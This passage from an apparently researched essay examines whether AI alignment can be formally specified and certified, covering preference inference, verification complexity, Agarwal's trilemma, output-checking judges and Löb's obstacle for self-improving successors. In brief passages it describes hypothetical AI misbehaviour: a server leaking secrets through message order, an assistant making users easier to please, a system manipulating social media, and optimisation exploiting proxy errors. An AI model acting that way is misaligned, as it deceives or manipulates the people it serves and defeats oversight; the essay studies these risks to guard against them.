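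Somebody also has to build the world model that supplies the probabilities. Ammann treats acceptable risk and trade-offs between people's preferences as open problems for the social sciences. The programme's goals include methods that let the people affected deliberate about these problems, and bargaining rules to combine their views. This seems right, but it means the mathematical work cannot start until people have agreed on the numbers.

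### A menu of permitted behaviours

Chlipala's most concrete proposal addresses a different problem, which is that a specification can leave some behavior open. If the specification lets his email server list an employee's messages in any order, the server can leak the boss's secrets through their order. Ten messages can appear in 3,628,800 orders, enough for a single list to encode the answers to 21 yes-or-no questions about the boss's mail.

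The loose specification lets the server choose afresh every time. If x is the state of the whole mail system and A(x) the set of acceptable lists, it requires that

for every x, output(x) is in A(x).

Chlipala would have people draw up a menu F of fixed functions, from which the system picks one and keeps to it. If v(x) is the part of the mail system that the employee may see, the specification becomes

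there is one f in F such that, for every x, output(x) = f(v(x)).

Since f never receives the boss's inbox, the inbox cannot affect the list. The menu might contain four functions that sort by date, sender, subject and size. The server's choice of function could reveal the answers to at most two yes-or-no questions, and only once. It would reveal nothing if the server chose before any mail arrived.

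The output has to include everything an outsider can observe. Even if the list and the response time are fixed, a spy whose program shares the same cloud computer may be able to see when the server writes to memory. Chlipala's group has used a similar approach to prove that compilers don't introduce timing leaks, so the idea works for at least one important kind of software. Compilers suit it well because they need the freedom to choose among many correct translations of each program, and a specification that allowed only one would rule out every improvement.

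His larger example is a menu of functions that all respect human rights but lead to very different designs for future factories. The system could then surprise people only once, when it chose a function, and the surprise would be harmless. Somebody still has to know that every function on the menu respects human rights. People can inspect four ways of sorting email one by one, but a menu broad enough for a general-purpose agent would be far too long to check that way. They would have to define it by a property such as "respects human rights", and the menu does not help them state that property.

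### What people do and what they want

Brown and colleagues' test needs the human's reward function. People can rarely state their values as a list of weights, and their behaviour alone isn't enough to infer the weights. Even for someone who always acts rationally, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including the one that assigns zero to everything. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2017 that the problem is much worse for real people, who make mistakes.

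A person's behaviour depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. Suppose someone walks around a flowerbed. They may like flowers and choose sensibly. Or they may hate flowers and always do the opposite of what would satisfy them. Or they may walk that way out of habit, in which case their preferences could be anything. If p is the rule "do whatever scores highest", q is the rule "do whatever scores lowest", and R is a set of preferences, then

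p(R) = q(−R),

because the highest score under R is the lowest under −R. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every garden that could ever exist, so further observation cannot separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not resolve this ambiguity either, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. Reversing both the preferences and the rule for acting on them makes the description barely longer, and explaining the behavior as habit requires no preferences.

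People work out what others want by making assumptions, for instance that someone who cries out when burnt dislikes being burnt. These assumptions are mostly reasonable, but some cases are contentious. Someone who scrolls through social media until three in the morning may be enjoying it or failing to stop. A specification derived from behaviour therefore has to include a rule for telling preferences from mistakes. Behaviour can't confirm that rule and a proof would assume it, so an auditor would have to judge it on moral grounds.

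### Long lists with gaps

Even if everyone accepted such a rule, human values might be too complicated to write down. *AI alignment at which abstraction level* discusses the complexity of value, the idea that no short description of what humans want exists. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2009 that value is fragile, so leaving out one part can ruin the result even if everything else is right. His example is boredom. A system that understood every human value except the wish for variety might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

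The garden example shows why omissions can do so much damage. Suppose the human also minds the robot crossing the neighbour's lawn, but the specification has features only for path and flowerbed squares. Lawn squares then carry no penalty, so a route entirely over the lawn scores 0, which is better than any other route, and a search would select it.

Current language models have learned a great deal about human values from text, without anyone having to write it all down. This is a good answer to the claim that AI systems cannot learn complex values, but it helps less with formal verification. A learned model of values could serve as the specification, and a proof could in principle refer to it, but no auditor could read its billions of weights to check whether it was right. Strong optimisation against the model also tends to exploit its errors. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*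 (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which increasing optimisation against a stand-in for the real goal first raised performance on the real goal, then lowered it.

Chlipala argues that if a specification contains N separate concerns and each pair can interact, a proof may have to deal with about N² cases. He compares humans to a legacy system, the old, undocumented software that engineers least like to specify, because evolution never selected our values for being easy to understand. He would therefore rather keep humans out of the top-level specification. A system could build its own models of people and prove that those models help with some simpler goal, just as the proof for his light bulb uses a programming language definition that auditors don't have to read.

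That worked for the light bulb because its top-level specification already stated what its owner wanted. For a general AI system, someone would have to find a goal that does not mention people but leads the system to treat them well. Chlipala leaves his example of one to a later article. It is hard to see how an auditor could recognise such a goal without checking its consequences for people.

He also criticises the best-known indirect approach, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI system works out what humans would want if they were wiser and better informed, then acts on that. The system would have to learn this by studying people, and it would have no values to restrain it until it had finished. It might manipulate everyone's social media to see how people react. Any rule against such methods would be part of the moral specification the system was supposed to discover.

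### Conflicting and changing values

So far the difficulty has been identifying human values and writing them down. Großmann argues that there is no single set of values to identify, because people's values differ, conflict and change over time.

Conflicting values cause problems even in small examples. Dennis and colleagues' aircraft needs a complete ranking of concerns. Suppose three people rank harm to animals, the aircraft and buildings from worst to least bad. Ann's order is animals, aircraft, buildings; Ben's is aircraft, buildings, animals; and Cat's is buildings, animals, aircraft. By two votes to one, they judge harming animals worse than harming the aircraft, harming the aircraft worse than harming buildings, and harming buildings worse than harming animals. Majority voting therefore gives the aircraft no consistent ranking. Großmann cites more general results of this kind, including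 an argument by Eckersley that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

Values also change. Chlipala points out that someone specifying the goal of alignment 150 years ago might have thought it obvious that only their own race deserved consideration. Even a flawless proof that a system met that specification would have preserved this view.

A specification could instead refer to whatever people value at the time, but AI systems can influence what people value. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". Suppose an assistant's specification requires that its users approve of its decisions. The assistant could meet this requirement by making better decisions or by gradually making its users easier to please. A proof that users will always approve would hold in both cases.

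What counts as acceptable can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone can tell. Later a new disease appears that depends on nearly the same binding, and the work turns out to be dangerous. He thinks people should judge a system against a target fixed in advance, since otherwise they could call almost any bad outcome misalignment afterwards. This is a point in favour of formal specifications, because nobody can quietly reinterpret a formula after seeing the results.

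Großmann adds that agreement with values does not carry over from single systems to groups. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. Organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical by those principles. He concedes that the agents may not have been perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiment therefore does not prove the general claim, but a certificate for one agent would still not cover the organisation.

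His conclusion that alignment is "fundamentally underspecified" is convincing if alignment means meeting a single target that covers all human values permanently. It does not rule out narrower targets, and he accepts that systems can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

### Fair procedures and partial agreement

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in 2025, according to Großmann, that AI systems should follow principles chosen through a fair process, because people will go on disagreeing about values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it only replaces the problem of specifying values with the problem of defining a fair process.

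Moving the problem may still be progress. People who disagree about almost everything often accept the same courts and elections, and a process can be run again when values change. Parts of such a process are also easy to certify. A proof could show that a program counted every vote according to the published rules, though not that the rules were fair. But the process would probably produce principles in ordinary language, which someone would still have to translate into logic. The smart home example shows how much can go wrong in that translation, even with a principle that philosophers have discussed for centuries.

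The other reply is to specify only part of what people value, which is all that Chlipala's phrase "in important dimensions" requires. Ann, Ben and Cat cannot rank animals, aircraft and buildings, but they might all agree that harming people is worse than harming any of these. A specification could include that and leave the rest open. The aircraft would then sometimes have no basis for choosing between two plans. Dennis and colleagues foresaw this problem when two policies apply at once, and noted that the agent would need another way to choose.

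In an automated search, the fitness criterion would determine whatever a partial specification leaves open. A partial specification therefore works best when what it leaves open doesn't matter much, or when people can control it in other ways.

### Which respects can be stated exactly

Current exact specifications mostly concern events inside a computer or at its boundary. For example, they can require that an agent never spend more than its limit, never open a network connection, or never let one user's secrets affect what another user sees. Two people who read such a specification should agree on whether a given run violates it. Some of these properties matter a great deal, since a system that cannot open a network connection also can't use one to copy itself to other computers. People can also state exactly that a program follows a particular ranking or menu, whether or not it is a good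 one.

Claims about the physical world can be just as exact, but only within a model. "The house evacuates in every fire" has a definite meaning once someone has listed the things that can happen in the house and what causes what. The claim does not cover a fire that starts in a way not on the list, or one that the sensors miss.

Nobody can yet state exactly what it means, in every situation, to avoid harming people, deceiving them or violating their rights. A proof could always use a narrower definition, such as counting as harm only a death or a hospital admission within a year of the system's action. But a search using that definition would not rule out a system that causes injuries that take thirteen months to appear.

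Statements about a system's aims are even rarer. Brown and colleagues give an exact one, but it applies only to agents that maximise a reward function and report it truthfully, and much of what people want to find out is whether an agent does this.

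## Theorems about certifying a single system

Even if everyone accepted an exact specification, someone would still have to prove that a particular AI system meets it. Several theorems limit how well any procedure can do this, but they fall far short of supporting some researchers' conclusion that nobody can ever certify an advanced AI system.

### No algorithm works for every program

The logician H. G. Rice published the most general of these theorems in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning its output for each input, rather than properties of its text, such as its length. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

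The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code, then runs forever if the output is "finishes" and stops if the output is "runs forever", so either output would be wrong.

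Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given shopping agent ever exceeds its credit limit. For any program M and input w, we can write an agent that runs M on w without buying anything, then spends twice its limit if M finishes. This agent exceeds its limit if and only if M finishes on w. Applying the algorithm to the agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The same argument works for other non-trivial properties, with only the agent's last step changed.

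Rice's theorem is about procedures that have to handle every program. It doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program, and insertion sort has a short proof of correctness. Someone who wants a trustworthy shopping agent can also reject any agent that begins by running an unknown program.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so in principle one could run it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. In practice this rarely helps, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. Whether a real system can be verified therefore depends on how much computation verification takes.

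### How hard neural networks are to verify

Many neural networks consist of simple nodes called ReLUs. Each node multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which of these two outputs every node gives, the network becomes a linear function, which is quick to check. But a network with n such nodes can have up to 2^n combinations to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 of these nodes each, which allows up to 2 × 10^90 combinations.

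One verification problem is to decide whether any input within given limits makes a system produce an output within given limits, for instance whether a nearby aircraft on a collision course can ever lead to the advice "clear of conflict". This problem is NP-complete. Checking a suggested input is quick, but a quick method for always finding such an input when one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a quick method.

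The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The condition "a or b or c", where 1 means true and 0 means false, becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A further node adds up the results for all the conditions in the puzzle. The total can reach the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that could quickly decide this for every network could also quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

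In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof. They also showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed bound.

This affects certificates in particular, because one bad input is enough to prove that a network can misbehave, while a proof that it can't may have to cover an enormous number of cases. Most complexity theorists believe that some harmless networks have no short proof of this in any system whose proofs are quick to check. Chlipala relies on checking being quick, but the time it takes grows with the length of the proof. Even an AI system with superhuman skill at finding proofs could not find a short one where none exists. Still, these are worst cases, and Katz and colleagues did prove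 several properties of their aircraft networks.

Language models use a different design, the transformer, in which each position in a text draws on other positions. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified version in which each position draws on exactly one other. They asked whether a given transformer accepts any text. If accepting a text stands for doing something forbidden, a transformer that accepts nothing is safe.

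This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and the time needed almost certainly grows doubly exponentially. This is because a transformer whose size grows only as a power of n can check whether its input is a correct count up to 2^(2^n), a number with 309 digits when n = 10. The shortest input that triggers the forbidden behaviour could therefore be more than 2^(2^n) symbols long, and tests on shorter inputs would not reveal anything wrong.

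No real model reads inputs that long. If a model can read at most a million tokens, any input that makes it misbehave is no longer than that, and running the model on it confirms the misbehaviour. This puts the problem back in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks, but there are still far too many inputs to check them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000,000 inputs of a million tokens. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such large counters and might be easier to verify. They leave open whether ordinary training ever produces the difficult kind. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), researchers have done little work on verifying transformers.

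Rice's theorem itself applies only to idealised transformers. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that these can carry out any computation, but the proof allows inputs of any length and rescales the attention scores as the input grows. A language model running in a loop with unlimited external storage would come closer to this ideal than the model alone.

### Agarwal's trilemma

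*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses such results to argue that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A tractable procedure's running time grows no faster than some power of the system's size. Any two of the three properties are possible. For example, a verifier that passes every system is complete and tractable, while one that works through every combination of ReLU cases is sound and complete but may take exponential time.

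Agarwal derives this trilemma from two barriers. The "semantic" barrier combines Rice's theorem with the result of Katz and colleagues. A sound and complete verifier for all systems would have to solve a problem that is undecidable for unrestricted programs and NP-hard for ReLU networks. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models have limited context and precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

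The "statistical" barrier is that a tractable verifier has time to try only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system might behave identically on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a simple family of systems, each of which takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a fixed threshold θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05.

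A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned, and one with θ = 0.06 is not. Their outputs differ only when 0.04 < x ≤ 0.06. A verifier whose test inputs all fall outside that interval must give both systems the same verdict, so it is unsound if it passes them and incomplete if it rejects them.

Agarwal also calculates how wide a range of aligned systems a sound verifier of this sort must reject. Wherever it places its n test inputs, they leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, the verifier wrongly rejects every system in the aligned half. For example, with nine tests at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and the boundary at 0.05, it rejects every aligned system whose threshold is above zero.

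### Reading the threshold

This argument works only if the verifier cannot look inside the system. A verifier that reads the code of one of these systems can find θ and compare it with 0.05. That check is sound, complete and very fast, so the trilemma fails for the example meant to illustrate it. Under Agarwal's definitions, the verifier receives the system itself, but the proof counts only the inputs the verifier tries.

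Even a black-box verifier can do better in this example, because it has the specification and can test x = 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 outputs 1 there, and the one with θ = 0.06 outputs 0. This one test gives the right verdict for every system except the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal's calculation avoids this result only by placing the boundary after the verifier has chosen its tests, as though the verifier did not have the specification.

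The statistical barrier is a good argument against certifying more complicated systems by black-box testing alone. A shopping agent could obey its credit limit except when an order contains one particular string of 40 letters. There are about 4 × 10^56 such strings, so testing would almost certainly miss it. Someone who could read the code might find the string, or prove that no string has this effect. The barrier matters in practice when a company lets outsiders use a model but not inspect its weights.

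A verifier that reads code can cover infinitely many inputs in one pass, and even Agarwal's own experiment uses a method that does this. Agarwal trained a small network to output at least 0.5 whenever both of its inputs were between 0.5 and 1, then applied interval bound propagation, which uses the weights to calculate bounds on each node's value. This certified the property on a box covering 49% of the region, but not on boxes covering 64% or more.

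The method failed on the larger boxes because it ignores how the values of different nodes depend on one another, though Agarwal presents the result as confirmation of the statistical barrier. If two nodes both carry the same number x, which lies between 0.5 and 1, the method concludes only that their difference is between −0.5 and 0.5, although it is always zero. These errors add up, and they grow with the size of the box. The network also got only 95% of a grid of test points right, so it may not have had the property everywhere, in which case it was correct not to certify the whole region.

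The semantic barrier alone creates a trilemma, even when the verifier is not limited to black-box access. Unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable for all ReLU networks. Anyone who wants a general verifier therefore has to give up one of the three, and completeness is the obvious choice if wrongly passing a system would be dangerous.

### Gödel, Trakhtenbrot and finite machines

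In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) derives a similar trilemma without the statistical barrier. His results about a fixed system draw on Rice's theorem and two other classic results, and he later extends them to systems that modify themselves.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent logic with checkable proofs and enough arithmetic has true statements that it cannot prove. For example, a shopping agent could work through every possible proof in such a logic and overspend only if it finds a proof that it never overspends. If the logic proves only true statements, the agent will never find that proof, because it would then overspend and the proved statement would be false. So the agent never overspends, but the logic cannot prove this, and a sound verifier that relies on the logic has to reject the agent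 even though it is harmless.

Nobody needs an agent like that. Gödel's theorem establishes that a sound verifier based on a fixed logic must be incomplete for some properties, but it gives no reason to think useful agents usually have this agent's problem.

The other result responds to the argument that real machines avoid undecidability because they are finite. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic (a standard logic for describing objects and their relations), whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof idea is to record a program's run in a table with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. For any program M, we can write a first-order statement that is true of a table exactly when the table records a complete run of M, from start to finish. A finite table like this exists if and only if M finishes,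 so an algorithm that could decide whether the statement is false of every finite table would solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property holds across all finite hardware configurations. He concedes that an algorithm can check one fixed finite system by exhaustive search. The search could take an enormous amount of time. He puts the number of chess positions at about 10^44, and a computer that examined 10^18 positions a second would need about 3 × 10^18 years to go through them.

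That is a large concession, because a developer normally wants a certificate for one particular system running on particular hardware. A proof can provide one without exhaustive search by exploiting the system's structure. Even a claim about infinitely many finite cases can have a short proof. For example, there is a short proof that insertion sort works for lists of every length. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can settle every such claim, but many individual claims remain provable. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a safety guarantee must cover all configurations because a general AI system might turn itself into any of them. That argument is about the system's successors, not about certifying the present system.

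### Keeping only systems with proofs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but point out that it concerns arbitrary systems, while developers can choose which systems to build. They propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. By induction, every system built this way has the property. There are infinitely many such systems, and a program could list them one by one.

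Always halting is a simple example of a property that carries over when parts are combined. Each layer of a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so any network with finitely many layers halts. Other properties don't carry over as easily. Two shopping agents that never spend more than $100 each can spend $200 between them, so a $100 limit on the total is guaranteed only if they share a budget.

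An automated search could build candidates only from approved components, or generate them freely and keep only those that come with a proof. CryptOpt does some of both, since its mutations are supposed to preserve what the program computes and a checker confirms the result.

Undecidability does not block either method, because the proof checker only has to decide whether a particular text is a valid proof that a candidate has the property, not whether an arbitrary candidate has it. Rice's theorem applies only to properties of the function a program computes. Having a valid proof attached is not such a property, since two programs can compute the same function when only one of them comes with a proof.

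Let A be the set of systems that meet the specification, and K the set of systems that have a proof the checker accepts. If the checker is sound, then

K ⊆ A.

For a property such as never overspending, Rice's and Gödel's theorems imply that some members of A are outside K. But a search that chooses only from K will never choose a system that violates the specification. Melo and colleagues describe an adversarial program that runs a supposedly perfect verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. A sound proof checker would never wrongly certify this program. At most, the program can make itself impossible to certify, like the agent that searches for proofs about itself.

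Melo and colleagues also recommend that AI systems always halt, and argue that their other properties then become decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed length, because an input of L bits has only 2^L possible values and one could check them all. They suggest about 2^80 as a practical limit on such checking, which would allow inputs of only ten ordinary characters. The claim is false if inputs can be arbitrarily long. Suppose the agent built from M and w is changed so that, on order number n, it runs M for only n steps and overspends if M has finished by then. This agent halts on every order, but whether it will ever overspend is still undecidable in general.

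Their most practical suggestion is a filter, in which a second program, the judge, checks each output before it takes effect. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead gives a standard one that the judge is known to accept. If the system and the judge always halt, the judge accepts every output that is released, however the system works inside. The judge has to run every time, and the standard output may be less useful than the one it replaces. A language model acting in a loop also needs a limit on the number of rounds. A judge that checks one output at a time can miss harm from several outputs combined.

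Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge, and they assume that someone has already done so. All the theorems rest on an assumption of this kind, and none of them concerns whether the specification captures human values. They would apply just as well if "aligned" meant "never prints the letter X". Even a verifier with unlimited computing power and none of these limits would pass the smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect and left people in a fire, if its specification was to follow that doctrine.

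### Good designs without proofs

A search that keeps only systems with proofs discards any good design it cannot find a proof for. Gumbau Mezquita makes this objection to proof-carrying code, arguing that an AI system that must prove each action safe could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

How much of a drawback this is depends on how often the search finds a proof. Suppose it generates 1,000 candidates that are capable enough and meet the specification. It will have about ten to choose from if it finds proofs for one in a hundred, but probably none if it finds them for one in 100,000. The theorems do not establish which rate is more likely.

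Some properties can be made provable with almost no change in what the system does. An agent may stay within its credit limit without anyone being able to prove that it always will. The proof becomes easy once a separate check enforces the limit, and the agent still makes the same purchases as before. This works whenever a program can recognise a violation before it happens and there is something acceptable to do instead. But an aircraft that is low on fuel may have no acceptable alternative, and nobody knows how to write a reliable check for whether advice is honest.

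Where no such check exists, the proof has to follow how the candidate works, and requiring one will probably exclude some kinds of candidate more than others. Sälzer and Lange's result means that networks with very few ReLU nodes are tractable to verify, but such networks can't do much. The most capable systems so far are large learned networks, for which the worst-case results are the most discouraging. A search that required proofs might therefore reject every capable design it found. It might instead find capable designs whose structure makes them easier to verify. Großmann, who is sceptical about certifying alignment in general, agrees that the worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

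Gumbau Mezquita is more pessimistic. Apart from his concession about fixed finite systems, he argues that any system expressive enough for general intelligence is impossible to certify because of that expressiveness. This does not follow from the theorems. Some interpreters (programs that run other programs) can run any program. It can still be easy to prove that such an interpreter never opens a network connection, whatever program it runs, because it may have no instruction for doing so. A system can therefore be completely general in what it computes and still have provable properties. But no algorithm can predict in general what the programs such a system runs will output, and most of what people want from an AI system depends on its output.

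## Theorems about systems that design their successors

A certificate covers one system, and an automated search may let that system design the next one. Developers could certify each successor separately, but a single argument covering all of them would be much better. The best-known attempt is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

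### A program that proves its own improvements

The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, trying out pairs that each consist of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof that it would help. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards, what the designers know about the surroundings, and a utility function u, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. A rewrite goes ahead only if the search proves that

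u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present program for now).

The rewrite may then replace any of the software, even the part that searches for proofs.

The right-hand side includes everything the present program might still achieve, including any better rewrite it would find by searching longer. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for an alternative, which is why Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal. He assumes that the axioms are consistent, because inconsistent axioms would let the machine prove any rewrite useful. The axioms also have to be true, because if they misdescribe the machine's surroundings, it could prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

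The proof doesn't have to calculate the exact utility on either side of the comparison. For example, if a machine will run for a long time, doubling the speed of part of its proof search will save more time than the change takes to make.

The machine may also change its own utility function, but only after proving that the change is better according to the old one. This requirement would normally protect the original goal, including any mistakes in it. If the designers wrote a function that counts sales and leaves out honesty, the machine would evaluate every later version by sales.

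Nobody has built a practical version, partly because the search takes so long. Schmidhuber's initial method gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks with the program's length. With ten possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets about one part in 10^30. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second would need about 30,000 years to give it a single step. Language models find proofs far more efficiently, as the work on Fermat's Last Theorem showed, so the search is probably no longer the main difficulty.

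The axioms are a harder problem, because nobody has any from which to prove that a new tool will make a coding agent more useful. That is why the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate. Each modification must be shown to improve a specified measure, with evidence strong enough to keep the risk of error over the whole series of modifications within a fixed allowance. For instance, an allowance of 5% spread evenly over 100 modifications leaves 0.05% for each.

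*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even with perfect axioms, any gate that accepts only proved improvements misses infinitely many real ones. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A computer could list every improvement that has a proof by working through all possible proofs. It could not list every real improvement, because it would have to recognise every program that runs forever without an answer. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of proved ones would give a complete list of real improvements, which is impossible.

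### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine that keeps its proof searcher will continue to base its decisions on proofs. This raises a difficulty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed in 2013 in their work on "tiling" agents, which build successors that share their essential properties, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a logic T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same logic. It can't work through the successor's actions in advance, since the point of building the successor is to find actions and proofs that the agent would miss. So it needs a general argument. The obvious one is that the successor will take action b only if T proves that b is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so b will be safe. The agent can confirm the first half by reading the successor's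 code. For the second half, it has to prove within T that

if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe,

even for actions whose safety it has not yet proved.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that blocks this step. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains, it applies to any logic at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. For any statement X,

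if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X.

The agent can therefore prove the implication only for actions that T already proves safe, where the implication adds nothing. If T proved the implication for every statement, it would prove it for "1 = 2", and by Löb's theorem T would then prove that 1 = 2. So a consistent logic of this kind can't prove that all its own theorems are true.

Löb's proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then X". Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to their own provability. Assume that T proves "if T proves X, then X", and reason inside T. Suppose T proves S. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves that it proves S. Since S is equivalent to "if T proves S, then X", T proves X, and by the assumption X is true. This establishes "if T proves S, then X", which is equivalent to S. So T proves S, hence T proves that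 it proves S, and therefore T proves X.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the three principles about provability that the theorem depends on, and shows that standard models of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle. It then constructs two logics that avoid the obstacle.

None of this is evidence that T is unreliable. People may have excellent reasons to think all its theorems are true, but an agent that accepts only what T proves can't use those reasons.

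An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker logic. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result, each agent can approve only a successor whose logic proves less than its own. Suppose T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on up to T₁₀. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, and so on. The tenth successor uses T₀, and the sequence ends there. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, which is undesirable in a system meant to improve itself.

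Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, made a version of the blocked step work in HOL4, a proof assistant. Kumar and others had already defined inside HOL what it means for a statement to be provable in HOL, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). To conclude that provable statements are true, Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove it exists. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because HOL with the extra assumption is stronger than the version of HOL it is used to justify. Extending the method further requires an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions.

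Stuart Armstrong pointed out that agents that reason with probabilities may not face the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. This theory describes when such agents would approve their successors, but a developer would still need a way to certify a particular successor.

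*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests the simpler remedy of reducing the successor to a theorem-proving assistant that cannot act on its own proofs. The original agent can then check each proof before acting, so it needs no general belief about what T proves.

### One proof system for the whole line

Chlipala's answer keeps that check but lets the successors act. He would fix one proof system, including its checker, at the start and require every successor to come with a proof written in that system. Successors would then never have to invent a new logic or prove a logic consistent.

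To see how this gets past Löb's theorem, take shopping agents and let R be the following property:

the agent never exceeds its own credit limit, and it hands control only to a program for which the checker has accepted a proof of R.

The definition refers to itself, but this is harmless because the second half concerns only which text the checker accepts. A proof that an agent has R traces through the agent's code and shows that every order passes the limit check and every handover passes the proof checker. It doesn't rely on the claim that whatever T proves is true.

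People outside the system can then argue by induction that every agent in the line stays within its limit. The first agent has R. If an agent has R, the checker has accepted a proof that its successor has R, and if T proves only true statements, the successor does have R. This argument moves from a statement being provable in T to its being true, which is the step Löb's theorem blocks inside T. People take that step once, outside T, and they had already taken it when they relied on the first agent's certificate.

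Chlipala would also accept a proof that a proof exists, which could be much shorter than the proof itself. This brings back the earlier problem, because T can't in general prove that "T proves X" implies X. Again, this isn't a problem for people who already believe everything T proves.

The remaining case is an agent that has to predict the effects of all its descendants before it builds any. By the argument above, no agent in the line can prove in T that all its descendants will stay within their limits. If an agent's rule for building successors requires such a proof, the agent might never build a successor. A Gödel machine is closer to this case, because u counts everything that later versions will do. Schmidhuber argues that one proof covers all later self-changes. That is correct if the proof exists, but Löb's theorem makes it much harder to find if the later versions will rely on proofs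 from the same axioms.

The fixed system also rules out successors that can be justified only with stronger axioms. This is probably a small loss, because the logics behind today's proof assistants can express nearly all of mathematics.

### A compiler that compiles itself

Compilers offer a working example of this kind of induction. The theorem about a verified compiler is that

compile(p) behaves as p does, for every source program p.

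A compiler is a program, so it can translate its own source code, s, if s is written in the language it accepts. By the theorem, the translated compiler behaves as s does, and s describes a correct compiler, so the translated compiler is also correct. The same reasoning applies each time a translated compiler translates s again, so one proof covers any number of generations.

Few verified compilers can compile themselves. Chlipala points out that CompCert, the best known, compiles C but is not written in C. The compiler in his own Fiat Cryptography cannot compile itself because it handles too little of the language it is written in. CakeML, which compiles a version of the programming language ML, does compile itself.

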